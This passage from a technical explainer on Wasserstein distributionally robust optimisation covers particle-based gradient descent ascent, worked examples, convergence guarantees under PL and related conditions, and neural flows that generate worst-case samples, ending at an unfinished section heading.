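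With several peaks, even the direction of the outer step can be ambiguous. In the periodic example, with data at 0, θ = 0 and γ = 4, the destinations −2.47 and 2.47 are equally good but give θ-gradients of 0.62 and −0.62 respectively. θ should stay at 0, where φ has a V-shaped minimum, but a step using either destination moves it away.

### One step for each side

Cheng and colleagues drop the inner loop. Their gradient descent ascent (GDA) takes one downhill step in θ and one uphill step in *T*, then repeats. The gradient in θ is the average of $\partial_\theta\ell(\theta,v)$ over the moved samples *v* = *T*(*x*), as in the double loop but with the current map in place of the best one. The gradient in *T* is

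$$\partial_T L(\theta,T)(x)=\partial_v\ell(\theta,T(x))+\frac{x-T(x)}{\gamma}.$$

The gradient of *L* with respect to the map is a vector field, with one vector for each input *x*. Adding a small displacement *s*·*u*(*x*) to the map changes *L*, to first order, by *s* times the average inner product of *u*(*x*) with the vector at *x*. Each vector is the sum of a term that pushes the sample towards higher loss and a term that pulls it back towards *x* in proportion to its distance from *x*.

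On a computer, the map reduces to a list of particles. Each training sample *x*ᵢ has a particle *v*ᵢ, which starts at *x*ᵢ and records the current value of *T*(*x*ᵢ). In iteration *k*, the program loads a batch *B* of *m* samples and applies

$$v_i^{k+1}=v_i^k+\eta\Big(\partial_v\ell(\theta^k,v_i^k)-\frac1\gamma(v_i^k-x_i)\Big),\quad i\in B,$$

$$\theta^{k+1}=\theta^k-\tau\,\frac1m\sum_{i\in B}\partial_\theta\ell(\theta^k,v_i^k),$$

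where η and τ are the step sizes. The particle update contains no factor 1/*m*, whereas software that differentiates the average loss over the batch returns each particle's gradient divided by *m*. An implementer must undo that division, or the particles will move *m* times too slowly.

The particles keep their positions from one iteration to the next, so the ascent for a new θ starts where the ascent for the previous θ ended. They influence one another only through θ. In *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics*, García Trillos and García Trillos had already proposed ascent-descent algorithms with interacting particles for adversarial training and derived equations for the limit as the number of particles goes to infinity.

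To judge convergence, Cheng and colleagues track two gradient norms:

$$\mathrm{GN}_\theta=\Big\|\frac1m\sum_{i\in B}\partial_\theta\ell(\theta,v_i)\Big\|,\qquad
\mathrm{GN}_T=\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i\in B}\Big\|\partial_v\ell(\theta,v_i)-\frac1\gamma(v_i-x_i)\Big\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

If both are zero on the full sample, the algorithm has reached a stationary point. This point may not be a worst case. For example, under the periodic loss with θ = 0, a particle that starts at 0 also has a zero gradient.

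### An iteration by hand

In a simple example, the loss is ½(*v* − θ)², the samples are −1 and 1, θ starts at 0.5, γ is 0.5, and both step sizes are 0.25. The gradient for a particle is (*v* − θ) − 2(*v* − *x*), and the gradient in θ is θ minus the mean of the particles.

Each particle starts on its sample, so the pull back towards the sample is zero at first. The particle at −1 has gradient −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and moves to −1 − 0.25 × 1.5 = −1.375. The particle at 1 has gradient 0.5 and moves to 1.125. The mean of the old positions is 0, so the gradient in θ is 0.5 and θ falls to 0.375.

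In the second iteration, the push on the first particle is −1.75 and the pull back is 0.75, so the particle moves by −0.25 to −1.625. The second particle moves to 1.25, and θ falls to 0.25.

| Iteration | First particle | Second particle | θ | GN for θ | GN for *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.118 |
| 1 | −1.375 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| 2 | −1.625 | 1.250 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.566 |
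| 3 | −1.781 | 1.375 | 0.141 | 0.344 | 0.426 |
| 10 | −1.940 | 1.947 | −0.048 | 0.051 | 0.071 |
| 20 | −1.998 | 1.996 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The limits −2, 2 and 0 match the formula for the quadratic loss, which stretches the data around θ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) = 2. θ passes zero at the fifth iteration and reaches −0.064 at the eighth before it turns back. θ moves toward the mean of the particles while the particles move away from θ, so θ and the mean oscillate around their common limit, with the oscillations shrinking by a factor of about 0.79 per iteration.

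An exact double loop would halve θ at every outer step, with no overshoot. But with the same step size of 0.25, each inner step removes only a quarter of the remaining error, and 15 steps leave about 1.3 per cent of it. Seven outer steps bring θ below a hundredth of its starting value at a cost of 105 steps per particle. GDA gets there in 20. (The comparison flatters GDA, because an inner step of size 1 would solve this particular quadratic exactly.)

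### Batches, momentum and the order of updates

With mini-batches, each iteration moves only the particles in the current batch, and the batches go through all the samples before repeating any. If there are 1,000 samples and each batch holds 100, every particle moves once in ten iterations, while θ moves in all ten. A smaller batch therefore slows the particles relative to θ, even when neither step size changes.

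Batches also make GN for θ harder to interpret. At the solution of the hand-worked example, the two particles' gradients in θ are 2 and −2, which cancel only when both particles are in the batch. A batch with only the particle at 2 would move θ from 0 to 0.5.

Momentum replaces each gradient by a running total of past gradients, in which older terms fade. For a particle, the update becomes

$$g_i^{k+1}=\nu g_i^k+\Big(\partial_v\ell(\theta^k,v_i^k)-\frac1\gamma(v_i^k-x_i)\Big),\qquad v_i^{k+1}=v_i^k+\eta\,g_i^{k+1},$$

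with a corresponding total for θ. While the gradient keeps its direction and size, the total approaches 1/(1 − ν) times the gradient. For ν = 0.7 the steps grow to about 3.3 times their plain length, and for ν = 0.9 to ten times.

Cheng and colleagues tried these options on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, each compressed to 32 numbers, with γ = 8 and both step sizes 0.01. For batches of 1,000, 500, 200 and 100, both gradient norms fell steadily after a short warm-up, and a momentum of 0.7 made them fall faster. The resulting images were almost identical for batches of 500 and 1,000, and slightly different for batches of 100.

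In the alternating variant, the program moves the particles first and then uses their new positions to update θ. In the hand-worked example, the new mean is −0.125, so the first step takes θ to 0.344 instead of 0.375. Using the new positions makes the circle shrink by a factor of 0.75 per iteration instead of 0.79. The convergence theory covers only the simultaneous version without momentum, though Cheng and colleagues expect it to extend to the alternating one with minor changes.

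### A regression problem in two dimensions

Cheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on a problem small enough to solve to high precision. They drew 200 points uniformly from the square [−1, 1]² and set the true response to a smooth bump centred at the origin, $y^*(x)=e^{-\|x\|^2/(2\cdot 0.5^2)}$. The fitted model applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the two coordinates, and the loss is half its squared error. Every iteration used all 200 points.

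With η = 0.2 and τ = 0.4, GDA converged in 373 iterations for γ = 0.5, 315 for γ = 1 and 240 for γ = 2. The particles moved further for larger γ. Both gradient norms fell exponentially, and the norm for *T* fell at least as fast as the norm for θ, although the particles had the smaller step size.

For the comparison they swapped the step sizes, to η = 0.4 and τ = 0.2, and ran both methods until both gradient norms were below 10⁻⁵. The double loop used BFGS, a standard method that builds up an estimate of curvature as it goes, and started each inner search from the particle's previous position. For γ = 0.5 the results were:

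| | GDA | Double loop |
|---|---|---|
| Updates of θ | 751 | 752 |
| Gradient evaluations for the particles | 751 | 1,078 |

GDA and the double loop started from the same values and reached the same stationary point. The double loop needed about 44 per cent more gradient evaluations, where one evaluation means computing the gradient once for every sample. Computing the destinations precisely did not reduce the number of updates of θ. The pattern was the same for γ = 1, with 640 updates for GDA and 643 for the double loop.

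Halving τ and doubling η roughly doubled the number of GDA iterations, from 373 to 751 for γ = 0.5 and from 315 to 640 for γ = 1. This suggests that θ was the bottleneck, which would explain why more accurate particles did not help.

The saving depends heavily on the inner solver. The double loop needed up to eight evaluations at the first iteration, but its average dropped towards one as θ settled, so by the end it was nearly a single-loop method. A fixed schedule of 15 inner steps would have taken 11,280 evaluations over the same 752 updates. BFGS also evaluates the loss at extra points during its line searches, and the count leaves out these evaluations.

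One problem with two input dimensions is weak evidence about training a large network. Cheng and colleagues attribute the exponential convergence to the simplicity of the example, which behaves almost as if it were convex in θ and concave in *T*. The example therefore doesn't test the hardest case for the double loop, where samples have several competing peaks. The image experiments of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues don't settle the comparison either, because their particle methods all take several inner steps per update of θ.

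GDA also works when θ is a decision instead of a model. For the six-fund portfolio in their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues ran 100,000 iterations for each of four values of γ, from 0.01 to 10, starting from equal weights. A softmax function turned θ into positive weights that sum to one, so θ needed no constraint. The initial particles were return scenarios drawn from a generative model of past returns.

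### Freezing the system under test

A tester who wants failures of a finished system sets τ = 0. The θ-update disappears, and what remains is

$$v_i^{k+1}=v_i^k+\eta\Big(\partial_v\ell(\theta,v_i^k)-\frac1\gamma(v_i^k-x_i)\Big).$$

Each particle now performs gradient ascent on its own fixed objective, independently of the others. The updates don't cycle, batching affects only memory use, and each particle can stop once its own gradient is small. The tester needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, but no access to the training procedure.

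Freezing the model changes the samples as well as the algorithm. If θ stays at 0.5 in the hand-worked example, the particles go to −2.5 and 1.5 instead of −2 and 2. They raise the frozen model's average loss from 0.625 to 2.5, and subtracting the transport penalty of 1.25 leaves a penalised value of 1.25. The samples from the joint run give the same frozen model a loss of 2.125 and a penalised value of only 1.125, because they are worst-case samples for θ = 0, the model that training produced. A tester who lets θ move and then reports the particles as failures of the original model therefore understates that model's weakness.

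Local peaks can cause a larger understatement. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who call the frozen update particle ascent, give a two-dimensional example whose loss has two long, narrow bumps, one of height 200 centred at (6, 2) and one of height 500 centred at (−6, −2). They set γ to 1/6. After 8,000 small steps, the particle that started at (−1, 1) has stopped at (2.17, 1.98) on the lower bump, and the particle that started at (1, −1) has stopped at (−3.96, −2.00) on the higher one.

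Exchanging the two destinations would leave the generated distribution unchanged but reduce the mean squared displacement from about 18.3 to 14.0, so the map uses more transport than necessary. This cannot happen in one dimension if the steps are small enough, because the particles then never overtake one another. The best correction, however, is to send both particles to the higher bump. The first particle's penalised value would rise from about 126 where it stopped to about 415 at the second particle's destination.

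Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore pool the destinations in a batch. They reassign each input to the destination that gives it the highest penalised value, resume the ascent from there, and repeat. They tested this by training classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, rose from 48.9 per cent with plain particle ascent to 54.5 per cent with reassignment. Training time rose from 1,320 to 3,612 seconds, partly because each reassignment compares every input in the batch with every destination.

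A particle that starts at a point of zero gradient, such as 0 under the periodic loss, will stay there, but a small random displacement at the start is enough to make it move. The tester has to run the ascent again for each new input, unless a neural network trained on the finished particles has learned the map.

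## Convergence guarantees and their conditions

Cheng and colleagues prove three results on how quickly GDA, or a variant of it, reaches a stationary point. The paper's abstract calls this convergence "global" because it holds from any starting point, but the results don't guarantee the best θ overall or the worst distribution overall. Each result also assumes that the adversary's or the model's problem has no stationary points that aren't optimal, so its usefulness depends on how often that is true.

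### Stationarity, smoothness and the PL condition

An algorithm rarely brings a gradient exactly to zero, so the theorems work with a tolerance. A point is ε-stationary for a function *f* if ‖∂*f*‖ ≤ ε there. For the game, a pair (θ, *T*) is (ε, ε′)-stationary if

$$\|\partial_\theta L(\theta,T)\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\|\partial_T L(\theta,T)\|_{L^2(P)}\le\varepsilon',$$

where the second norm is the root mean square over the data.

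Smoothness limits how fast gradients change. With *z* = (θ, *v*), the loss is *l*₀-smooth if

$$\|\nabla\ell(\tilde z)-\nabla\ell(z)\|\le l_0\|\tilde z-z\|$$

for all pairs of points. The transport penalty adds 1/γ, so the whole objective has the constant *l* = *l*₀ + 1/γ. A step of size 1/*l* is short enough that gradient ascent on a fixed objective always improves it.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition concerns the adversary's objective for a single input, *h*(*v*) = ℓ(θ, *v*) − ‖*v* − *x*‖²/(2γ), whose maximum is *h*\*. The condition holds with constant μ > 0 if

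$$\tfrac12\|\nabla h(v)\|^2\ge\mu\,\big(h^*-h(v)\big)\quad\text{for all }v.$$

Under PL, the further a point lies below the maximum, the steeper the slope there must be. This rules out valleys, saddles and lower peaks, because the gradient is zero at all of them and PL allows a zero gradient only at the maximum. Strongly concave functions, whose downward curvature is at least μ everywhere, satisfy PL, but a PL function can also curve upward in places, provided it keeps rising towards its peak. If θ is fixed, PL is enough for gradient ascent to converge to the maximum. With step size 1/*l*, each step multiplies the remaining gap by at most 1 − μ/*l*.

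### A fast adversary

The first result covers the min-max problem, with small steps for θ and larger ones for *T*. It assumes that the loss is *l*₀-smooth, that φ has a finite lower bound φ\*, and that for every θ and almost every input *x*, *h* has a unique maximiser and satisfies PL with the same μ. Let κ = *l*/μ, which is at least 1. With step sizes η = 1/*l* and τ = 1/(40κ²*l*), GDA needs at most

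$$K=\frac{320\,\kappa^2 l\,\Delta}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \Delta=\phi(\theta_0)-\phi^*+\tfrac18\big(\phi(\theta_0)-L(\theta_0,T_0)\big),$$

iterations to produce a pair with ‖∂φ(θ)‖ ≤ ε, ‖∂_θ*L*‖ ≤ √2·ε and ‖∂_T*L*‖ ≤ ε/κ. Halving ε quadruples the bound.

The proof tracks the quantity *V* = φ(θ) + ⅛(φ(θ) − *L*(θ, *T*)). The first term is the worst-case loss to be minimised, and the bracketed difference is how far the current map *T* falls short of the best one.

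- PL implies that a map with a small gradient is close to the best map: ‖*T* − *T*\*(θ)‖ ≤ ‖∂_T*L*‖/μ. The θ-step uses particles that are not yet at their best destinations, so its gradient differs from the true gradient of φ, but by at most κ‖∂_T*L*‖.
- The *T*-step reduces the shortfall by an amount proportional to η‖∂_T*L*‖². If τ is small enough compared with η/κ², this gain outweighs the error in the θ-step.
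- *V* therefore falls in every iteration by at least (τ/8)(‖∂φ‖² + 2κ²‖∂_T*L*‖²). Since *V* can never drop below φ\*, these terms have a finite sum, and one of the first *K* must be small.

The guarantee is stronger for the adversary than for the designer. At this iterate, the particles lie within a root mean square distance of ε/*l* of the true worst-case map for the current θ, but θ may be only a local minimum or a saddle point of φ.

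### The bound and the steps used in practice

For the loss ½(*v* − θ)² with γ = 0.5, *l*₀ and 1/γ are both 2, so *l* = 4. The downward curvature of *h* is 2 − 1 = 1, so μ = 1 and κ = 4. Under the theorem, the particles' step size is η = 1/4. The step size for θ is of order 1/(κ²*l*) = 1/64, or 1/2,560 with the constant from the proof.

The hand-worked example with samples at −1 and 1 set both step sizes to 1/4. From the same starting point, Δ is 0.328, and for ε = 0.01 the theorem guarantees that GDA meets the convergence criterion within 67.2 million iterations. GDA takes about 5,900 iterations to meet it with the theorem's step sizes, and 23 with both set to 1/4.

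The bound also worsens as γ approaches 1, where this problem no longer has a solution. The product κ²*l* is 21 at γ = 0.1, 64 at γ = 0.5 and 2,439 at γ = 0.9.

Because κ is at least 1, the theorem requires the step for θ to be at most a fortieth of the step for the particles. Cheng and colleagues set the θ step to half the particles' step when they compared GDA with the double loop, and used equal steps in their main image experiments. They suggest that the separation into a fast and a slow variable may be needed only for the proof, since GDA converged without it.

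Gradient descent-ascent with equal step sizes does not converge on every problem that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a smooth function on a square that is strongly convex in one variable and PL in the other, with a single stationary point. When both variables move at the same speed, the path converges if it starts close enough to that point, but from a whole region of other starting positions it circles the point forever. Swapping the two players gives an example in which the adversary's problem is strongly concave and the model's is PL. With only one data point, any such function can serve as the objective *L*, because the loss can be chosen to cancel the transport penalty. The proof assumes infinitesimally small steps, but Mourrat expects the discrete algorithm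 to behave the same way. Equal steps may be a sensible first choice, but a tester who uses them has to monitor the gradient norms.

### A fast model

The second result covers the max-min problem, so θ is the fast variable. The adversary now tries to raise

$$m(T)=\min_\theta L(\theta,T),$$

the penalised loss that remains after the model has adapted to the shifted data. The result needs a finite upper bound on *m* and a loss with continuous second derivatives. Its main condition is that every map *T* the algorithm visits satisfies

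$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim T_\#P}\big[u^\top\partial^2_{\theta\theta}\ell(\theta,v)\,u\big]\ge\mu\|u\|^2\quad\text{for all }\theta\text{ and }u,$$

meaning that the average loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction *u* of θ. Cheng and colleagues call the set of such maps the good set. (They also require the property to survive, with a smaller μ, in a neighbourhood of the set.)

The condition is weaker than convexity for each sample because it applies to the average over samples. In linear regression, one sample *v* contributes the curvature matrix *vv*ᵀ, which is zero in every direction perpendicular to *v*. If the samples span the whole space, their average curvature is positive in every direction. A map that moved all the data onto one line through the origin would lose this property and leave the good set.

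The conclusion and proof are similar to those of the first result, with τ = 1/*l* and η = 1/(40κ²*l*), and the number of iterations is again *O*(κ²*l*/ε²). The final θ is close to the best response to the final map, but the map is only a near-stationary point of *m*.

The condition does not restrict how the loss curves in *v*, so it can hold at a large γ. But nobody can verify it before the run, because it concerns the maps the run will produce. In their two-dimensional regression, Cheng and colleagues computed the curvature matrices numerically and found them positive definite in every case they observed. That is evidence only about the values of θ they examined, and the theorem requires strong convexity over all θ. Strongly convex functions grow without limit, so the loss can't be one if it stays bounded as θ varies. This excludes the periodic loss, and squared error when both the prediction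 and the target lie between 0 and 1.

The condition is also hard to meet for neural networks, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A strongly convex function has only one minimiser, so the condition could hold for all θ only if the best network had identical units throughout each hidden layer. The theorem suits linear regression or regularised logistic regression far better than it suits the image classifiers in the same paper.

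### A proximal step for the particles

The third result permits negative curvature in θ and several peaks in *v*. It replaces the particles' gradient step by a proximal step, a small optimisation that stays close to the current position:

$$T^+=\underset{V}{\operatorname{argmax}}\Big\{L(\theta,V)-\frac{1}{2s}\|V-T\|^2_{L^2(P)}\Big\},\qquad 0<s<\frac1\rho.$$

Here ρ bounds both the upward curvature of the loss in *v* and its downward curvature in θ. The extra penalty makes every particle's subproblem strongly concave for any γ. The particles then move a fraction η/*s* of the way to *T*⁺, and θ takes an ordinary gradient step computed at *T*⁺. Cheng and colleagues call this a one-sided proximal point method because only the adversary takes proximal steps.

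The condition on the loss is interaction dominance. For every map the algorithm visits and for all θ, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\partial^2_{\theta\theta}\ell+\partial^2_{\theta v}\ell\,\big((s^{-1}+\gamma^{-1})I-\partial^2_{vv}\ell\big)^{-1}\partial^2_{v\theta}\ell\Big]\succeq\bar\mu I,$$

with the derivatives evaluated at (θ, *T*⁺(*x*)). The first term is the loss's own curvature in θ. The second is never negative, and it grows with the strength of the interaction between θ and *v*. If θ moves, the adversary adjusts, and the adjustment raises the loss that the model faces. A strong enough reaction makes the model's problem convex even when the loss is not.

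For example, take ℓ = 1 − cos *v* + 3θ*v* − ½θ² with γ = 4 and *s* = 0.5. The loss curves downward in θ, and at θ = 0 the adversary has the same two competing peaks as under the periodic loss. The expression in brackets is

$$-1+\frac{9}{2.25-\cos v}\;\ge\;-1+\frac{9}{3.25}\approx1.77,$$

so interaction dominance holds for every map. If the coupling term is θ*v* instead of 3θ*v*, the expression is at most −0.2 and the condition fails.

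The proof reduces this method to the previous result by showing that the proximal scheme is the same as GDA on a smoothed version of the objective, which interaction dominance makes strongly convex in θ. The number of iterations is again *O*(κ̄²*l̄*/ε²), where the bars denote the constants of the smoothed problem. For the quadratic loss with γ = *s* = 0.5, κ̄²*l̄* is about 21 instead of 64. Each iteration takes more computation because the proximal step is itself an optimisation, and the iteration count excludes the computation within that step. Cheng and colleagues expect that a few gradient steps could replace the proximal step with a similar guarantee, but they don't prove this.

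### Does the rate hold for every γ?

Cheng and colleagues write that their rate holds for all values of γ. The exponent of ε is indeed the same for every γ, but whether the theorems apply at all depends on γ and on the loss:

| Loss | γ | PL in *T* | Strong convexity in θ | Interaction dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(*v* − θ)² | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 − cos(*v* − θ) | 0.5 | yes | no | no |
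| 1 − cos(*v* − θ) | 4 | no | no | no |
| 1 − cos *v* + 3θ*v* − ½θ² | 4 | no | no | yes |

The quadratic loss at γ ≥ 1 is outside all three results for a simpler reason: the adversary's payoff has no finite bound.

By Mourrat's one-dimensional test, a non-constant, twice-differentiable function on an interval satisfies PL for maximisation exactly when its second derivative is negative wherever its first derivative is zero. Under the periodic loss with θ = 0 and γ = 4, the objective for an input at 0 has zero gradient at *v* = 0, but its second derivative there is 1 − ¼ = 0.75, so PL fails. PL also fails for every other input within about 2.55 of 0, because the objective has a valley and a second, lower peak. These inputs make up 98.9 per cent of data from N(0, 1).

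For small γ the adversary's problem is strongly concave and PL follows. For γ above 1/ρ, Cheng and colleagues simply assume PL, and this assumption is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose the loss has upward curvature greater than 1/γ at some point *v*₀. Then the input

$$x_0=v_0-\gamma\,\partial_v\ell(\theta,v_0)$$

has zero gradient at *v*₀, although *v*₀ is not a peak. PL fails at *x*₀ and, for any fixed μ, at all inputs close enough to it. If data can occur anywhere, as under a normal distribution, PL for almost every input therefore rules out every γ above 1/ρ. It can hold at a larger γ only if all such points *x*₀ lie outside the range of the data.

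The PL condition can hold when θ is fixed. For example, with the periodic loss at θ = 0 and γ = 4, an input near π has only one stationary point, so data concentrated there satisfy PL. In training, however, the theorem requires PL for every θ, and some θ will always put the valley among the data.

The algorithm can succeed even where PL fails. In the frozen periodic example, gradient ascent started at the input itself finds the better peak for each of those 98.9 per cent of inputs, except an input at exactly 0. The theorem cannot be used to explain this success or to predict when it will end.

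### The defence of PL and its possible relaxations

Cheng and colleagues concede that pointwise PL is "somewhat strong", but defend it as a way to express how the quadratic penalty keeps the map regular. Under PL, the best map can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 1/(γμ), so it is continuous and a neural network can represent it. This makes the condition desirable, but gives less reason to expect it to hold at large γ, where the best map can jump.

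One of the two proposed relaxations replaces the PL condition for each input with an error bound averaged over the data, ‖∂_T*L*‖ ≥ μ‖*T* − *T*\*(θ)‖, and assumes some regularity of *T*\*. Requiring this bound for every map gains little, because one can alter a map on any group of inputs and leave it optimal elsewhere, so the averaged bound implies the same bound for almost every input. Requiring it only for the maps that the algorithm visits would be a real extension, since the condition could then ignore peaks that no particle reaches.

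The other relaxation allows several equally good maximisers. They could form a connected ridge or plateau, but the relaxation would not cover two separate peaks on a line, because the gradient vanishes somewhere in the valley between them.

### What remains unproved

None of the three results guarantees a global solution of the game. Work from 2026 closes part of this gap when the loss is convex in θ. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues analyse a designer who takes *H* gradient steps against an imperfect adversary. They show that the average of the designer's iterates has a penalised worst-case loss within

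$$\frac{G\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|}{\sqrt H}+\text{the adversary's average error}$$

of the global minimum, where *G* bounds the gradients in θ. The adversary's error is the gap between the penalised value of its map and the best possible value. The result needs no PL condition, but it moves the difficulty into that error, which nobody can compute without solving the adversary's problem globally.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the error is at least 1/(2γ) times the wasted transport, the amount by which the map's mean squared displacement exceeds the squared *W*₂ distance. In their example with two bumps, where 1/(2γ) = 3, exchanging the destinations reduces the mean squared displacement by 4.3, so the error is at least about 13. Sending the stranded particle to the higher bump would raise the average penalised value by about 144. A worst-case map must therefore have no wasted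 transport, but a map with no wasted transport can still have a large error.

*Riemannian ascent–descent for nonconvex nonconcave minimax landscapes*, a 2026 paper with applications to DRO, takes convergence to "basin saddle points" as its goal.

The theorems also don't show that the min-max and max-min problems have the same value. Equality mainly requires convexity in θ. The expected loss is linear in *Q* and the squared distance is convex in *Q*, so the adversary's payoff is concave over distributions even when the loss is not concave in *v*. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses a classical minimax theorem to prove equality for a related set of distributions when the loss is convex in θ. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) identifies conditions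 under which one can compute an equilibrium by solving finite convex programs. The loss of a deep network is not convex in θ, so the two values can still differ, as they did for the periodic loss.

The theorems do not bound sampling error, the difference between the solution for a finite sample and the solution for the population. They are about averages over *P*, but their proofs never use its density, so they also apply to full-batch GDA on a fixed sample. With the quadratic loss and 200 draws from N(0, 1), the solution for θ is the sample mean, which has a standard error of 0.07. Driving both gradient norms below 10⁻⁵ does not reduce that error. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) addresses the statistical side of transport-based DRO. A complete guarantee for generated samples would have to combine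 such a result with the optimisation error.

The three theorems do not account for mini-batch noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) finds that stochastic GDA falls short of the best achievable rate under PL, even when the step sizes can depend on the problem's constants. That analysis assumes fresh samples for every gradient, whereas the particle algorithm reuses the same samples. In their April 2026 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues themselves describe a substantial gap between the theory and finite-sample, stochastic and neural implementations.

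Cheng and colleagues deliberately left the neural network that learns the map out of the theory, to keep approximation error and network training out of the proofs. On the training inputs, if the network's outputs are within a root mean square distance *a* of the particles, and the particles are within *b* of the worst-case map, then the generated distribution is within *a* + *b* of the worst-case one in *W*₂. No theorem yet bounds *a* for new inputs.

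## Neural networks that generate new worst-case samples

Gradient descent ascent finds worst-case counterparts only for the training samples, and running the ascent again for each new input takes many evaluations of the tested system's gradient. A neural network that approximates the map from inputs to worst-case samples can transform a new input with a small, fixed amount of computation, but it introduces some error.

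### What a list of points leaves out

Some earlier solvers are even more restrictive. Xu and colleagues compare FlowDRO with one for robust hypothesis testing, where a detector must tell two classes apart while an adversary shifts the distribution of each. The solver keeps all the probability on the *n* training points of the two classes together. For each class, it decides how much probability to move from every point to every other point, so its linear program has about *n*² variables. Xu and colleagues say the computation grows on the order of *n*⁴, so doubling the data multiplies it by 16, and they consider about a thousand points infeasible.

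An adversary of this kind can move probability from a 0 to an 8 in the training set, but it cannot produce a digit halfway between them. To draw new samples, the user picks a training point according to the new probabilities and adds Gaussian noise, whose direction is random and unrelated to the loss. Smoothing the detector in the same way makes it usable on new data, but Xu and colleagues object that the smoothed detector is no longer minimax optimal.

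Methods that let each point move freely, such as the double loop of Sinha and colleagues, avoid the large program and can reach points outside the data. But they still need a new search for every input.

### Training a flow on the penalised loss

FlowDRO represents the map as motion over time. An input starts at *x*(0) = *x* and moves for one unit of time, with a velocity that a neural network *f* computes from the current position and the time:

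$$T_\varphi(x)=x+\int_0^1 f(x(t),t;\varphi)\,dt.$$

Here $\varphi$ stands for the network's weights and has no connection with the worst-case loss φ(θ). A network that specifies a velocity in this way is a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. Xu and colleagues freeze θ and look for the weights that maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell(\theta,T_\varphi(x_i))-\frac1{2\gamma}\|T_\varphi(x_i)-x_i\|^2\Big],$$

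which is the sample version of *L*(θ, *T*) with the network in place of an unrestricted map.

The solutions of such an equation never cross, so the map is one-to-one. When the loss is differentiable, this restriction does not rule out the best map. Rearranging the condition for a best destination *v* gives *x* = *v* − γ∂ᵥℓ(θ, *v*), so *v* determines *x*, and two inputs never share a best destination. The map is also continuous, so it cannot exactly match a best map that jumps.

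A single flow that has to carry the data a long way is hard to train. Xu and colleagues therefore build it from *K* smaller flows, or blocks:

1. Train the first block on the data with penalty parameter γ₁.
2. Freeze the block and pass every training sample through it.
3. Train the next block on the moved samples, with its own γ. The penalty now counts only the distance from the samples' new positions.
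4. Continue until there are *K* blocks, or stop earlier if the damage to the system is already large enough.

Each block is penalised only for the distance it moves the samples itself, so the finished flow does not solve the original problem for any value of γ. For example, with the loss ½*v*₁² + ¼*v*₂² and data from a standard normal distribution in the plane, a perfectly trained block with γ = 0.5 stretches the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 4/3. Two blocks therefore stretch them by 4 and 1.78, with a root mean square displacement of about 3.10. The true worst-case map for that radius stretches the coordinates by 4.04 and 1.60, which a single step would produce at γ ≈ 0.75. At γ = 1, the sum of the two blocks' parameters, the problem has no maximum.

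In this example, the expected loss after two blocks is 8.79, only slightly below the 8.80 under the true worst case. The radius is harder to guess from the settings, so a tester has to measure it on the moved samples. Blocks with a small γ also behave like local ascent. Each block's objective has a single peak, and together the blocks move an input up the slope where it started, even if a higher peak lies elsewhere.

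Evaluating the network *f* takes the most computation. The standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver evaluates it four times per time step, so one pass of *n* samples through *K* blocks with *S* time steps each takes 4*SKn* evaluations. FlowDRO's CIFAR-10 experiments used three blocks of three steps, or 36 evaluations per image. Training one block for 15 passes over the data took 180 evaluations per image, not counting gradient computation.

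Computing those gradients requires working back along each sample's whole numerical path. Xie and Cheng (2025), in *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space*, explain that ordinary continuous-time flows take a lot of computation to train, both because of this dependence on simulated paths and because computing likelihoods requires the divergence of the velocity. FlowDRO's objective contains no likelihood, so it avoids the divergence, but every update of its weights also requires the gradient of the tested system's loss at the moved samples.

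### Fitting a network to the particles

Cheng and colleagues separate the search for destinations from the training of the network. GDA moves the particles, and the network learns to reproduce their positions by minimising the matching loss

$$\mathcal L(\varphi)=\frac1m\sum_{i\in B}\|T_\varphi(x_i)-v_i\|^2.$$

Each iteration draws a batch *B*, takes one GDA step for its particles and for θ, and then takes one or more gradient steps in $\varphi$ on the pairs (*x*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ). The network has the residual form $T_\varphi(x)=x+R_\varphi(x)$. Its last layer starts at zero, so the network initially maps every input to itself, matching the particles' starting positions.

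The network can start learning from the particles before they reach their final positions. Even early on, the particles have moved in roughly the right direction, and the network keeps updating as they move further. Cheng and colleagues compare this to distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's outputs.

The matching loss also indicates how far the network's outputs fall short of the highest penalised objective. Suppose θ is fixed and the particles have reached their best destinations. The gradient of the penalised objective is zero there and changes at a rate of at most *l* = *l*₀ + 1/γ, so missing a destination by a distance *d* lowers the objective by at most *ld*²/2. The average shortfall on the training inputs is therefore at most *l*/2 times the matching loss. If the tested system has a very steep loss, *l* is large, and the shortfall may be considerable even when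 the matching loss is small.

Training the network this way requires neither an ODE solver nor the gradient of the tested system, which only the particle updates need. The network's errors also don't affect θ, because θ trains on the particles. In FlowDRO's robust training, θ instead trains on the output of the flow, with a few steps on the flow followed by one step on θ. If the flow is too weak an adversary, θ will look more robust than it is.

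However, the matching network can only be as good as the particles it learns from. If a particle has stopped on a low peak, the network learns to send similar inputs there too. Each particle also belongs to one stored sample, so the method reuses the same samples many times. FlowDRO could instead train on a fresh sample at every step if a generator supplied them.

### Fitting a velocity to the particles

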